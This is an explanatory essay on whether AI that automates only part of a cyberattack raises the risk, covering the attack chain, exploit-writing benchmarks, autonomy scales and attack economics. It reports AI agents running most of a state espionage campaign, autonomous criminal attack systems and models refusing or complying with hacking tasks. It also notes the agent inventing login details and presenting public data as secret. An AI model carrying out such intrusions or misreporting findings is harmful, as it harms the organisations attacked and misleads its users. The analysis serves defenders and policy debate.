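# Must AI be able to hack anything to threaten cybersecurity, or is automating part of an attack enough?

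## How a cyberattack is built up, and what the dispute is about

A cyberattack is a deliberate attempt to break into or disrupt computer systems without the owner's permission. Attackers do it for money, for secrets or to cause damage. They have automated parts of the work for decades. The early internet had worms, programs that copied themselves from machine to machine without human control, and anyone can download tools that scan networks for weak spots. Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can now write code and operate other software, so they can take over steps that used to need a skilled person.

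People who work on security disagree about how much danger AI adds. The partial-automation view is that automating some steps of an attack is enough to raise the risk materially. The limits view is that AI's remaining failures, or bottlenecks it doesn't affect, keep the added risk small for now. Both are claims about the steps of an attack, so it helps to know what those steps are.

### One intrusion from start to finish

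A hypothetical firm that makes kitchen cabinets has forty employees, one office server, and a contractor who looks after the computers on Fridays. A criminal group wants to lock the firm's files and demand money for the key, a crime known as a ransomware attack.

The group first looks for a target by scanning the internet for machines that run a certain remote-access product. It finds the cabinet maker, a firm it has probably never heard of, running an old version. This step is called reconnaissance. MITRE, a US non-profit that keeps a public catalogue of attackers' behaviour called ATT&CK, defines it as gathering information to plan future operations.

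Then the group needs a way in. The old version contains a vulnerability, a flaw in software or its configuration that lets someone do what they should not be able to do. The manufacturer released a patch two months ago, but the contractor has not installed it. The group could also send an employee a message that tricks her into typing her password into a fake page (phishing), or buy a password that leaked from somewhere else. If it can log in with a real password, it does not need a software flaw. Ordinary methods like these account for most incidents in practice. According to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* (2026), the annual review of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) found that 88% of incidents at large organisations began with exploitation of public-facing applications, phishing, misuse of valid accounts, or exploitation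 of remote services.

The group uses the flaw to run commands on one machine inside the firm, a step called initial access. The account it controls can do very little, so it looks for a way to gain higher permissions, which is called privilege escalation. It finds that the contractor once saved an administrator's password in a file. With that password it spreads to the file server and the machine that holds the backups, a step called lateral movement. The time between initial access and the first move to another machine or a higher privilege is the breakout time. Defenders watch it closely because if they notice the intruder within that time, they may limit the damage to one computer instead of the whole business.

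The group reaches its goal only at this stage. It copies the customer records (exfiltration), destroys the backups and locks the files. It then has to negotiate the ransom and launder the money, neither of which has much to do with hacking.

The whole sequence, from choosing a target to reaching the goal, is called the attack chain. The idea comes from military planning. Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin, working at the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin, brought it into computer security in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense* (2011), with seven phases that roughly match the story above. They concluded that a defender can stop an attack by blocking any one phase, because the intruder has to get through all of them. But they had in mind a well-resourced group that returns to the same target repeatedly, which lets defenders learn from each attempt. By contrast, a ransomware group that fails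 at the cabinet maker just moves on to the next target on its list.

They also noted that once such an intruder was inside, the work was largely manual, with "hands on the keyboard". Worms had automated the spread of an attack long before, but people still had to decide what to do next inside an unfamiliar network. AI agents, programs in which a model acts in a loop and chooses its own next step, might now take over those decisions.

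### Finding a flaw, exploiting it, and attacking someone

News about AI and hacking often conflates finding a vulnerability, writing an exploit, and carrying out an attack, which are quite different in difficulty. An exploit is code or a procedure that makes use of a vulnerability. The cabinet maker's flaw was an n-day, a publicly known vulnerability that usually has a patch but is still open on machines that nobody has updated. A zero-day is a vulnerability that has no patch when attackers start to use it. Researchers often use "zero-day" more loosely, for any flaw that the software's maintainers did not know about, so an AI can be credited with finding many zero-days that nobody has used in an attack.

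Work on the Firefox browser early in 2026 shows that a model can be much better at finding vulnerabilities than at exploiting them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in March that Claude Opus 4.6 had found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox in two weeks. Mozilla, the browser's maker, rated 14 of them high-severity. Anthropic's researchers then gave the model the flaws it had reported and asked it to write exploits that could read and write a file on the target machine. They ran the test several hundred times, at a cost of about $4,000, and the model succeeded twice. Even those two exploits worked only because the researchers had switched off some of the browser's defences, including the sandbox, which limits the damage such a flaw can do.

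A month later the gap had mostly closed. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, repeated the experiment with Anthropic's next model and got 181 working exploits, still against the browser's JavaScript engine and not the whole browser. Anyone who relies on the limits view therefore has to account for how quickly a measured weakness at one step can go out of date. But the same model also found a flaw in a virtual machine monitor, the software that cloud companies use to keep their customers' systems apart, and could not produce a working exploit for it.

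Writing an exploit also has stages. A proof of concept shows that a flaw is real and that an outsider can trigger it, but not that anyone could do harm with it. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports results from ExploitBench, a test built by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd. The test uses 41 patched flaws in V8, the engine that runs web pages' code in Chrome, and divides exploit writing into 16 capabilities in five tiers. Every model tested could trigger the flaws. Claude Mythos Preview reached the top tier, where the attacker can run any code within the engine's process, on 21 of the 41. Only one other model reached that tier, on two flaws, and it needed specially built software around it.

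Even a perfect exploit is only part of an attack. It would have given the ransomware group only its foothold at the cabinet maker. Hutchins and colleagues pointed out that an intruder wastes a zero-day, a brand-new exploit, by reusing tools and servers that the defenders already recognise. Somebody with a stolen password can also carry out a ruinous attack without finding a flaw or writing any exploit code, so a model that could do neither could still help a criminal, for instance by writing the phishing message.

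### How much of the work the AI does

At the lowest level of automation, the AI gives advice. The attacker asks it what an error message means or what to try next, but carries out every step of the attack. At the next level, the AI carries out single steps, such as searching code for flaws or sorting through stolen documents, and returns the results to the attacker.

At the next degree of automation, the AI runs the attack chain and people make decisions at a few points. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes such a case. A group that Anthropic believes is Chinese state-sponsored used Claude against roughly thirty organisations and got into a small number of them. People picked the targets and stepped in at perhaps four to six decision points per campaign, while the AI did 80–90% of the work. The AI also invented login details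 and presented public information as secret, mistakes that Anthropic called an obstacle to full autonomy.

At the highest degree of automation, the AI runs the whole attack chain alone. In November 2026 Google reported that it had found a criminal's system that studies newly released patches, works out which flaws they fix, writes exploits and launches them with no person involved (Business Standard, *Google flags first autonomous AI cyberattack, warns of growing threats*, 2026). Google's researchers added that attack frameworks of this sort currently give up stealth for speed (TechRadar, *Google claims it has seen the first fully autonomous cyberattack*, 2026). A month earlier, the security company Symantec had described an agent designed to take up to 100,000 actions without asking anyone. Symantec captured the agent's instructions with a decoy that did not run the attacker's tools, so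 the evidence shows what the agent was designed to do, but not what it achieved (Infosecurity Magazine, *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks*, 2026).

Several researchers have proposed finer scales. Mayoral-Vilches (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, borrowed the idea of the levels that engineers use for self-driving cars:

| Level | Name | What the AI does, and what is left to people |
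|---|---|---|
| 0 | No tools | Nothing; people do everything by hand, which is impossible in practice |
| 1 | Manual tools | No AI; software runs commands, people make every decision |
| 2 | LLM-assisted | Suggests plans and writes code; people carry them out |
| 3 | Semi-automated | Plans, scans and exploits in well-defined situations; people handle the unusual cases |
| 4 | Cybersecurity AIs | Covers the whole security assessment, including suggested fixes; people oversee it |
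| 5 | Autonomous | Everything, in all conditions, with no human involvement |

In mid-2025 he placed the best systems at Levels 3 to 4 and called Level 5 aspirational. His main example was XBOW, an AI tester that had reached the top of a leaderboard for reporting software flaws. Its makers advertised it as needing no human input, yet their staff reviewed its findings before submitting them.

The scale suits the security testers he wrote it for better than it suits attackers. Level 4 differs from Level 3 largely in the ability to propose fixes, which attackers don't need. XBOW's staff reviewed its reports because the leaderboard's rules on automated tools required it, but criminals don't have to follow such rules. Level 5 requires both that no person takes part and that the system copes with every situation, yet an attacker can let a system run alone even if it can't cope with everything.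 Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, argue that autonomy is a design decision separate from the agent's capability, and they grade it by the user's role, from operator to observer. Researchers who build attacking agents seem to have given them autonomy despite their limited capability. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) put 39 of 47 offensive systems at Level 3 of its own scale, most of them running without human approval, even though planning errors and lost context still caused most of their failures.

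### Two positions that can both be true

*Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2025), by the security specialists Heather Adkins, Gadi Evron and Bruce Schneier, presents the partial-automation view. It argues that AI agents can be useful to attackers without being better than people at a task, as long as they excel in at least one of speed, scale, scope or sophistication. The limits view starts from AI's shortcomings. AI may fail against a hardened system, one with up-to-date patches, restricted access and security controls switched on, or it may not speed up the parts of the crime that were already slow.

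These claims do not conflict. AI may be unable to break into an arbitrary system and still raise the risk, just as a cheap tool for opening one common make of lock would lead to more burglaries without threatening a bank vault. The NCSC has made both claims. In May 2025, in *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, it judged fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks unlikely before 2027 and expected that skilled people would still be needed. Whether the system Google found counts against that forecast depends on how strictly one reads "advanced". The same assessment called it almost certain that AI would make cyber threats more frequent and more intense. The centre's chief executive, Richard Horne, expressed a similar view in November 2026. As The Straits Times' *Britain must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* (2026) reports, he warned of a possible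 unprecedented rise in incidents, which he attributed to old, tolerated weaknesses that attackers can now find and exploit on a huge scale rather than to new methods invented by AI.

The dispute doesn't depend on whether AI can hack every target, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the ransomware group used to try 500 firms a year and got into 2% of them, which made ten victims. With AI it tries 5,000. The AI is less skilled than the group's own people and succeeds only 1% of the time, but the group now has fifty victims, and it may never have attacked a hardened system. This increase illustrates the partial-automation view. Now suppose the group has only enough people to negotiate with twelve victims a year. It can't make use of most of the fifty break-ins, so the number of ransoms hardly rises, as the limits view would predict.

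Hardly anyone in the debate asks for literal perfection, then, and OpenAI does not ask for it in the risk thresholds it sets for its own models. The real disagreement is about how much the risk changes, for whom, and when. Much of it concerns uplift, which is how much more an attacker achieves with AI than the same attacker would without it. The answer can differ a great deal between attackers. The NCSC expected only highly capable states to get the full benefit in advanced operations in the near term, with novices gaining from a low base. It can differ between victims too, since the NCSC also foresaw a divide between systems that keep pace with AI-enabled threats and a large number that do not. The two views part on five points:

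- They disagree about which steps hold attackers back, because speeding up a step that was never slow changes little.
- They disagree about how much failure an attacker can afford, given that a miss which costs a ransomware group nothing may expose a spy who has only one target.
- They judge differently how close AI is to breaking into hardened systems, and how fast it is getting there.
- They read the record of real attacks in different ways, one side seeing the start of a steep rise and the other seeing familiar techniques used on targets that were already weak.
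- They disagree about whether defenders, who can use the same models to find and fix flaws first, gain as much as attackers do.

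## The case that automating part of an attack is enough

Supporters of the partial-automation view argue that AI can threaten cybersecurity without being a brilliant hacker. Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) write in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*: "What matters is not flawless performance but the change in cost and scale." They argue that a shortage of skilled people has protected most computer systems for more than a decade. An attacker with a few experts could target a handful of valuable systems, or run crude automatic tools against everybody, but had too few experts to tailor an attack to each of ten thousand small firms like the cabinet maker. If AI takes over part of the experts' work, that protection weakens, even if the AI does the work less well.

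### Speed, scale, scope and sophistication

In the best-known version of this view, Adkins, Evron and Schneier claim that excelling in one of these four dimensions is enough. They don't define the four precisely, so an example of each is useful.

Automating a step of an attack can make it faster. In July 2026 Adam Kues, a researcher at the security company Searchlight Cyber, had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra look for a way into WordPress, a program that runs many websites. The model found two flaws and combined them into a complete exploit that needed no password. This took a little over ten hours, compared with weeks or months for a human researcher, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Build WordPress Exploit Using OpenAI's GPT*.

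Scale is the number of targets an attacker can handle. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) measured the cost of having a model write a phishing email for one person, based on that person's public social media posts. With GPT-4o, each email cost $0.002 to $0.004, so 100,000 of them would cost $200 to $400. A person who spent ten minutes writing each one would need about eight working years.

Scope is the range of systems or tasks that one attacker can handle. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, set up five web servers that ran different software in four programming languages. They gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet control of each, as if an attacker had already broken in, and used the same instruction every time to tell it to change the login code to pass on users' passwords. The model made a working change on all five at the first attempt, though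 it failed to restart one server. Any reasonably good programmer could do this to one server, but writing a conventional program that could do it to all of them had always been hard.

Sophistication is the difficulty of the problems an attacker can solve. PHP, the programming language behind a reported 70% of websites, had a weakness that researchers had suspected since 2004 but could not turn into a working attack. Sundararajan's *Black October* describes how two security groups using AI did so in October 2026. Attackers were soon trying to exploit the flaws millions of times, and many organisations had still not installed the patch, according to Information Age's *Hackers exploit critical PHP flaws in the wild*.

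The list is older than the present models. Schneier (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Attack/Defense Balance*, wrote that computers traditionally excel at speed, scale and scope. By the time of his book *A Hacker's Mind*, he expected future AI hackers to have sophistication as well, as Harvard Magazine's *Prepare for AI Hackers* recounts. AI brings speed and scale to steps that used to take judgement. This answers the objection that, if one dimension is enough, it's unclear what AI adds, since worms and scanners have had speed and scale for decades. Those older tools were fast only at steps that somebody could reduce to fixed rules beforehand. For example, a program could send a million identical emails but couldn't write a million different ones.

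Even so, "one of four" is too loose if taken literally. The Berkman Klein Center's *Will AI take your job?* (2025) summarises an essay about jobs in which Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders advised looking for bottlenecks in each of the four dimensions to find where AI has value. The same advice applies to crime, since a group that already has more targets than it can handle gains very little from finding targets a thousand times faster.

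### When an attack pays

The four dimensions describe what AI may be good at, but not when an attacker would profit from it. For that, Carlini and colleagues use a simple model, which they adapted from earlier work on the economics of ransomware. It covers criminals who want money and are short of both cash and working time. It leaves out states, which already had the resources they needed and, in the researchers' view, had little to gain from the models of 2025. For a criminal group:

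value of an attack = (profit per victim × number of victims) − cost of finding the flaw and building the exploit

The attack is profitable when this value is above zero. The last term in the formula is the cost of the exploit, which the group pays once, upfront, however many machines the exploit then works on. The group therefore breaks even when the number of victims equals the cost of the exploit divided by the profit per victim.

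In a hypothetical example, a group clears $40 per victim after paying for everything that follows the break-in. If hiring a specialist to find a flaw and write the exploit costs $100,000, the group needs 2,500 victims to break even. If AI cuts that cost to $2,000, the group needs 50.

This changes which software is worth attacking. Suppose the group can choose between a program with 5 million users and one with 1,000, and can reach one user in ten:

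| Invented program | Victims | Gain before the cost of the exploit | Result with a $100,000 exploit | Result with a $2,000 exploit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million users | 500,000 | $20,000,000 | Gain of $19,900,000 | Gain of $19,998,000 |
| 1,000 users | 100 | $4,000 | Loss of $96,000 | Gain of $2,000 |

The price of the exploit hardly matters for the popular program, but the lower price turns an attack on the rarely used one from a loss into a small profit, and there are a great many rarely used programs. The table is unrealistic in giving both programs the same exploit cost, since a popular program has usually had more testing and is harder to break. But as Carlini and colleagues point out, attacking a program with a thousandth of the users costs more than a thousandth as much, because someone still has to understand the program first.

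Rarely used software also tends to be badly protected, because attackers had no reason to study it and so honest researchers had little reason to either. Large companies pay tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars for reports of serious flaws, while a small project often has nobody in charge of security.

Carlini and colleagues tested the idea with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model that is now old. They had it read the code of 200 Chrome browser extensions, which are small add-on programs, each with fewer than 1,000 users. The model reported flaws in 54 of them. The researchers checked these by hand and confirmed 19, three of them high-severity. The test cost $270, or $90 per high-severity flaw, but the model could not yet build and test the exploits. The researchers concluded that such an attack would not have been profitable at the time, because companies with millions of users were offering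 only about $500 on average for reports of the same type of flaw. They wrote to the developers of the faulty extensions, and only one replied.

Their other experiments were about the first part of the formula, the profit per victim. Ransomware treats every victim alike because it would take too many staff to study each one and work out what that person would pay most to protect. The researchers gave this job to a model, using half a million emails from the bankrupt energy company Enron. The model found twice as many passwords as a standard search tool, with fewer false alarms, though it cost $60 to $100 instead of $1.50. A stronger model worked out without help that one employee was having an affair with a colleague, which a blackmailer could use. Running that model on the whole collection would have cost several thousand dollars.

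In 2025 these attacks worked but were probably too expensive to be profitable, as Carlini and colleagues said. They expected falling prices to change this. In the password search, the small model GPT-4o mini already did better than the original GPT-4, at less than a hundredth of the price.

A year later, finding a flaw in neglected software cost well under their $90. Researchers from the security companies TrendAI and CHT Security took three days to build a system that searched WordPress plugins, the add-ons that give a website extra features. In 72 hours it found more than 300 critical flaws that the plugins' makers did not know about, at roughly $20 each, according to Help Net Security's *$20 per zero-day is already the WordPress plugin reality* (2026). The system also tested its findings on a running copy of the software, which removed over 80% of the false alarms. Carlini and colleagues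 had to do that testing by hand. Steven Yu of TrendAI warned against reading too much into the price, because volunteers write many of these plugins, their quality varies widely, and $20 would not buy a flaw in well-kept software.

Kues's exploit seems to contradict him, because it cost about $25 and worked against WordPress itself, which is well known and actively maintained. It is better evidence than the plugin figure that cheap discovery is no longer confined to the weakest software. But the plugin figure is a better guide to costs, because it comes from hundreds of flaws. The $25 covers only a successful search by a specialist who knew what to ask for, and a fair average would also include the searches that found nothing.

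### How much success a dollar buys

The break-even model assumes that the exploit works once the group has paid for it. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (Guo, Potter and colleagues, 2025) allows for failure. If a target is worth *V* to the attacker, and an attack costs *C* and succeeds with probability *p*, the attacker can expect to gain *p* × *V* − *C*. The attack is therefore worth trying only if *p* is greater than *C*/*V*.

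An attacker can raise *p* by spending more, but this also raises *C*/*V*. Extra spending makes sense only while each additional dollar adds more than 1/*V* to the probability of success. Guo and colleagues therefore see the success rate per unit of cost as the key quantity. They expect AI to raise it because AI can replace labour and because tools made for defenders and ordinary programmers work just as well for attackers.

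By the same inequality, a target is worth attacking only if its value exceeds *C* divided by *p*. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a team of experts spends $5,000 on each target and succeeds one time in ten. The team should ignore any target worth less than $50,000. An AI agent that spends $100 on each target and succeeds one time in fifty makes a profit on any target worth more than $5,000, provided that a failed attempt costs the attacker nothing further. This example supports the partial-automation view because the AI can profitably attack less valuable targets even though it is only one-fifth as likely as the experts to get in.

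Guo and colleagues argued that AI would raise success per dollar, but they did not measure it. Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) measured it in *Beyond Success Rate*, using 39 hacking puzzles from professional competitions. GPT-5.5 solved 94% of them, at $1.16 per solved puzzle. DeepSeek v4 Flash, an open-weight model, solved 76% when it could spend at most 80 cents on each attempt and 86% when the limit was $2.10. Spending more did solve more puzzles, and the amounts were small. But every puzzle has a solution and no one defending against the attack, so breaking into a real company could cost far more.

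Both models also need an estimate of a target's value, and the number of users can be a poor guide to it. Zhuo and colleagues expect attackers to enter through components that hardly anyone maintains and then move into more sensitive systems. An obscure program may have only a hundred users, but if one of them is a hospital, an average of $40 per victim badly understates what the flaw is worth.

### Ability without skill

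Cheaper attacks change who can attack and which targets are worth the trouble. In *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (July 2026), Bruce Schneier distinguishes skill, which is what a person has learned, from ability, which is what a person can get done. For most of history the two went together. In 1998, seven members of a hacker group called L0pht told a US Senate committee that they could take down the internet in 30 minutes. Schneier thinks this was partly bravado, but anyone who could do such a thing had to know a great deal about computers.

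Later, people derisively called "script kiddies" ran attack tools that others had written, without understanding how the tools worked. They could carry out some attacks with almost no skill, and the number of potential attackers grew as the tools spread. Schneier sees AI as a much larger step in the same direction. An AI agent can often adjust an attack that doesn't fit the target, which a script kiddie couldn't do.

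Schneier worries about this because people usually pick up a profession's norms while they learn its skills. Doctors know how to poison people, and bridge engineers know how to bring down a bridge, but very few ever do. Schneier attributes this to the moral code that comes with long training. Somebody who gets the same ability from an AI system has skipped the training and may never have learned that moral code.

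A commenter on Schneier's essay suggested instead that long training works as a filter. Teachers tend to fail students who seem dangerous, and impulsive people rarely last ten years. Even if that's right, Schneier's conclusion stands, because AI lets people avoid the filter too. A more serious problem is that hacking was never much like medicine. Many capable attackers taught themselves, outside any profession, and others work for criminal groups or governments that want them to attack. AI therefore probably removes less moral restraint in hacking than it would in medicine, and mostly removes the years of effort that kept out people who were tempted but not committed.

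Another reader argued that the number of unskilled attackers makes no difference, because a defence that stops one of them stops them all. This is a good point about hardened systems. But many weak systems have escaped so far only because nobody got round to attacking them, and with more attackers they will be attacked sooner.

Greg Otto, a reporter at the cybersecurity news site CyberScoop, knows the industry but has no coding experience. Otto (2026), in *I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before*, describes how he used two free AI models to look for a flaw. One of them, Google's Gemini Flash 3.8, helped him choose where to look. He wanted software that people used but that thousands of experts had not already examined, and he settled on a WordPress file-management plugin that runs on more than 40,000 websites. At first he didn't know what the terms in the code meant, and he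 followed the AI's directions. Six hours later he had found, tested and reported a real flaw. An outside organisation confirmed it within a day, and it now has an entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities.

The flaw was modest. It lets an attacker change the site through a logged-in administrator's browser, but only if the administrator falls for a trick. Otto doubts that the flaw will matter much. He also wrote about an attempt that worked. AI must have led many beginners to flaws that weren't there, since the talk that gave him the idea was about the worthless AI-written reports now overwhelming the volunteers who maintain open-source software.

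Still, the cost was low. If we assume his time is worth $30 an hour, the search cost $180. At $40 per victim, as in the earlier example, five victims out of more than 40,000 sites would cover that. They would not cover the work that comes after finding the flaw, none of which Otto did.

Developers try to keep such people out by training their models to refuse. Schneier doesn't expect this to work in the long term, because he says smaller open-weight models have no such safeguards and are just as good as the leading ones. Kassianik and colleagues' puzzle results support much of this. Claude Fable 5 refused all 117 attempts, while DeepSeek v4 Flash refused none and came within eight percentage points of the best score. But Schneier overstates how well the smaller models do on harder work. Only two models reached the top tier of ExploitBench, the test of Chrome exploits described earlier. A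 beginner with a freely available model can probably make a lot of progress attacking weak software, but much less against a modern browser.

### What the argument depends on

If AI makes one step of an attack cheaper, the attacker saves at most what that step used to cost. Suppose a criminal group spends $100,000 on a campaign. If the exploit accounts for $90,000 of this and AI makes it almost free, the group can run nearly ten campaigns for the same money. If the exploit accounts for only $10,000, the group saves about a tenth of its budget and its operations change little. The argument that partial automation is enough therefore largely fails unless the automated step makes up a large share of the attack's cost.

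The break-even formula makes the later costs easy to overlook, because the profit per victim is what remains after paying them. The $40 in the example might be $100 of income minus $60 spent on sorting the stolen files, pressuring the victim and moving the money. If those later costs were $99, the group would make only $1 per victim, and even the $2,000 exploit would need 2,000 victims instead of 50. If they were $100, the group could not recover the price of any exploit. The Enron experiments suggest that AI could also lower these costs, or raise the income, by doing the reading that criminals have no time for.

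Some attackers gain nothing from cheaper discovery of flaws because they don't pay for exploits. They buy stolen passwords or use published exploits for flaws that are already known (n-days).

Automating one step can also leave most of the time and expense in the next one. In the WordPress plugin project, people needed 30 to 60 minutes to check each flaw, which Yu told Help Net Security was the main bottleneck. At that rate, checking 300 flaws takes 150 to 300 hours, after 72 hours of scanning. At a hypothetical wage of $50 an hour, the human check would cost $25 to $50 per flaw, more than the AI's $20. A criminal could save that money by skipping the check and trying the exploit on real websites.

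The argument also depends on someone doing the rest of the attack. Otto's only way to make money from the flaw was to report it for a reward. A criminal in his position would have to sell the flaw, find partners or get AI to carry out the remaining steps.

According to Infosecurity Magazine, brokers reportedly pay up to $500,000 for an exploit like the one Kues's model produced for $25. That price depends on scarcity, and it will fall if many people can produce such exploits in an afternoon. Sellers would then earn less, but more criminals could afford one. Carlini and colleagues note that once a criminal can run code on a victim's machine, they can turn to a well-developed market for tools to carry out the ransom attack itself. For attacks on popular software, then, a person who can do only one step has a reasonable chance of finding others to do the rest.

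For rarely used software, however, two parts of the partial-automation case conflict. The break-even model predicts the biggest change for programs with few users, but a broker has little reason to buy a flaw in a browser extension that 600 people have installed, and a skilled partner won't want to spend a week on it for a share of $2,000. The attacker can profit from such small targets only if AI also does most of the work after the flaw is found, on hundreds of different programs, with very little human attention. That requires much more than a cheap way of finding flaws, though the AI still wouldn't need to be able to break into a hardened system.

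## The case that AI's limits still keep the danger small

People who think that AI adds little danger for now tend to give two reasons together. One is that the models aren't good enough: they go off course in long operations, they need an expert to direct them, and nobody has shown them compromising a network that a security team is actively defending. The other is that attackers don't need better tools, because stolen passwords, old software flaws and rented criminal services already give them access. It helps to consider these reasons separately because they rest on different facts.

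The break-in at the cabinet maker shows how the two arguments differ. According to the argument from ability, an AI working alone would probably have got stuck somewhere between the first machine and the backups. The argument from need is that the group managed without AI, so it doesn't matter whether an AI would have got stuck. A better model could quickly refute the argument from ability without weakening the argument from need.

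### The argument from ability

The argument that AI's limits keep the danger small was easy to make in autumn 2025. In Transformer's *AI cyberrisk might be a bit overhyped*, John Halstead of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, pointed out that a serious attack involves many different kinds of task and a lot of independent work in unfamiliar systems. He thought an AI that could break into the most secure systems, which defeat even the best human hackers, would be close to artificial general intelligence. Bruce Schneier told the same outlet that early attempts to have an AI break into a network on a general instruction had gone poorly, though not hopelessly.

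Halstead also argued that the limited cost of past cyberattacks is a reason for calm, regardless of what AI can do. The costliest was probably NotPetya, at about $10 billion, and even very large attacks usually cost hundreds of millions. But those figures come from a time when skilled people had to plan every serious attack, so they are a poor guide to a time when unskilled people can plan them too.

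The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a government-backed research review published in February, found that AI systems could do many single steps of an attack but could not reliably carry out a long sequence. They ran irrelevant commands, lost track of where they were in the operation, and failed to recover from simple errors without human help. People therefore still broke each operation into manageable pieces. There were no reports of a general-purpose AI system carrying out a real attack from end to end. The review also warned against reading too much into test scores. One system finished in the top 3% of a hacking competition for high-school students but solved none of the challenges in a professional one.

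Long operations are much harder than single steps because they give an agent more chances to fail. Suppose an attack has 30 steps and any mistake ends the attempt. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time completes 0.95³⁰ of its attempts, or about 21%. At 99% per step, it completes about 74%. Real agents can retry, so getting better at recovering from mistakes also raises the success rate. A small improvement on single steps can therefore turn a model that mostly fails into one that mostly succeeds, so claims about what AI can't do may become outdated with very little warning.

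In *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, in spring 2026, Jiwon Lim still called autonomous attacks "largely aspirational". Her example was a breach of nine Mexican government agencies. One capable person used Claude Code and ChatGPT to survey hundreds of servers and improve exploits quickly, but directed every stage. Less skilled criminals did worse. Two ransomware programs shared encryption faults that came from templates generated by an AI tool, and beginners often can't recognise such mistakes. Lim only partly supports the limits view, though. She thought the urgent problem was that AI makes ordinary attacks faster, cheaper and more accessible, which is close to the partial-automation view.

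By May, much of the discussion was about the need for human expertise. Companies testing Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber found the models worked best alongside experienced researchers, according to Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention*. About 30% of the flaws the models reported to the security company Palo Alto Networks were false alarms, though the share fell as the models got more information about the company's systems. Cisco, which makes network equipment, considered the output worthless without human review. Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of curl, a widely used data-transfer program, said Mythos had found one minor flaw in it and raised several false alarms. Yet Palo Alto Networks also found 75 flaws with the models' help, compared with its usual five to ten a month.

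Much of this is now out of date. The February statement about end-to-end attacks held until November, when Google described the criminal system that ran with no person involved. On 1 December the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported that two OpenAI models had taken over a hardened simulated company network in every completed run. The models had an objective and no human help, and the faster one typically took about 15 hours, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The best models can therefore finish at least some long operations without an expert directing them.

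The February review's claim that current AI systems cannot break encryption because they lack precise numerical reasoning also looks doubtful. In early December the US National Security Agency warned that discoveries by leading AI companies, alongside possible advances in quantum computing, were a "significant threat" to systems that protect key information, according to CBS News' *British spy chief warns of AI risks, calls for global agreement*.

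The claim about defended networks has held up better, though it has narrowed. In April, AISI could not say for sure whether Mythos would succeed against "well-defended systems", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*. The network breached in December had automated protection on its machines but no team, human or AI, responding to the alarms. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said the result does not show that a model could evade a capable security team or that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation (Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*). As of December 2026, the argument that AI lacks the ability rests mostly on the effect of alert defenders.

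Supporters of the partial-automation view can accept all these limits. The limits make the danger small only if an attacker gains little from an AI that needs help, and the Mexican case suggests the opposite. Chris Anley, chief scientist at the security company NCC Group, replied to the February review that attackers already use AI to find flaws and develop exploits, so the lack of full autonomy doesn't remove the risk (TechInformed, *AI still can't run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans*). Even Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of claims about AI, granted that Mythos might "wreak havoc" while remaining unreliable outside fields like coding and mathematics (*What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*).

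The need for expertise also hinders attackers less than it hindered the companies in May. Lee Klarich of Palo Alto Networks told Axios that the expertise needed is knowledge of how attacks work, which attackers have. Limits that appear only at well-defended networks also don't protect weaker ones. Haigh thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own, given the security practices that the NCSC commonly sees.

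### The argument from need

*Machine Speed is a lie* (September 2026), by Marcus Hutchins, who writes as MalwareTech, makes the fullest case that attackers have little use for better AI. Hutchins stopped WannaCry, a ransomware worm that infected millions of computers in 2017. He is not the Hutchins of the 2011 paper on the attack chain. He spent more than a decade as a threat intelligence analyst and has seen the source code and control systems of some of the largest criminal operations. Few people have had that access, so his testimony is valuable but hard for others to check.

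Hutchins starts from the fact that most attacks were automated long before AI. In 1988 the Morris worm infected a tenth of the internet in under 24 hours. In 2003 SQL Slammer's infections doubled every 8.5 seconds, and the worm reached almost every vulnerable system within ten minutes. An empty server connected to the internet today will probably receive hundreds of thousands of automated break-in attempts a day. Language models are slow by comparison. Hutchins reckons that WannaCry could have infected hundreds of systems in the time ChatGPT takes to answer "hello".

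Worms could follow only fixed rules, but one of his examples, Emotet, still got much of the benefit of tailored phishing emails without any AI to write them. Emotet, which had infected 1.6 million systems by January 2021, searched each victim's inbox for unanswered messages and replied to them with malicious emails. The recipients got a reply from somebody they knew, in a conversation they had started.

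Hutchins accepts that in a ransomware attack on a company, initial access is often automatic but people still gain higher permissions and spread through the network by hand. But he thinks attackers could have automated the manual steps years ago with a simple script, because the routes through most company networks are so similar. Administrators leave passwords to powerful accounts on ordinary machines, as the cabinet maker's contractor did, or use the same password everywhere. He believes attackers haven't written the script because they already succeed often enough that it isn't worth the time and money.

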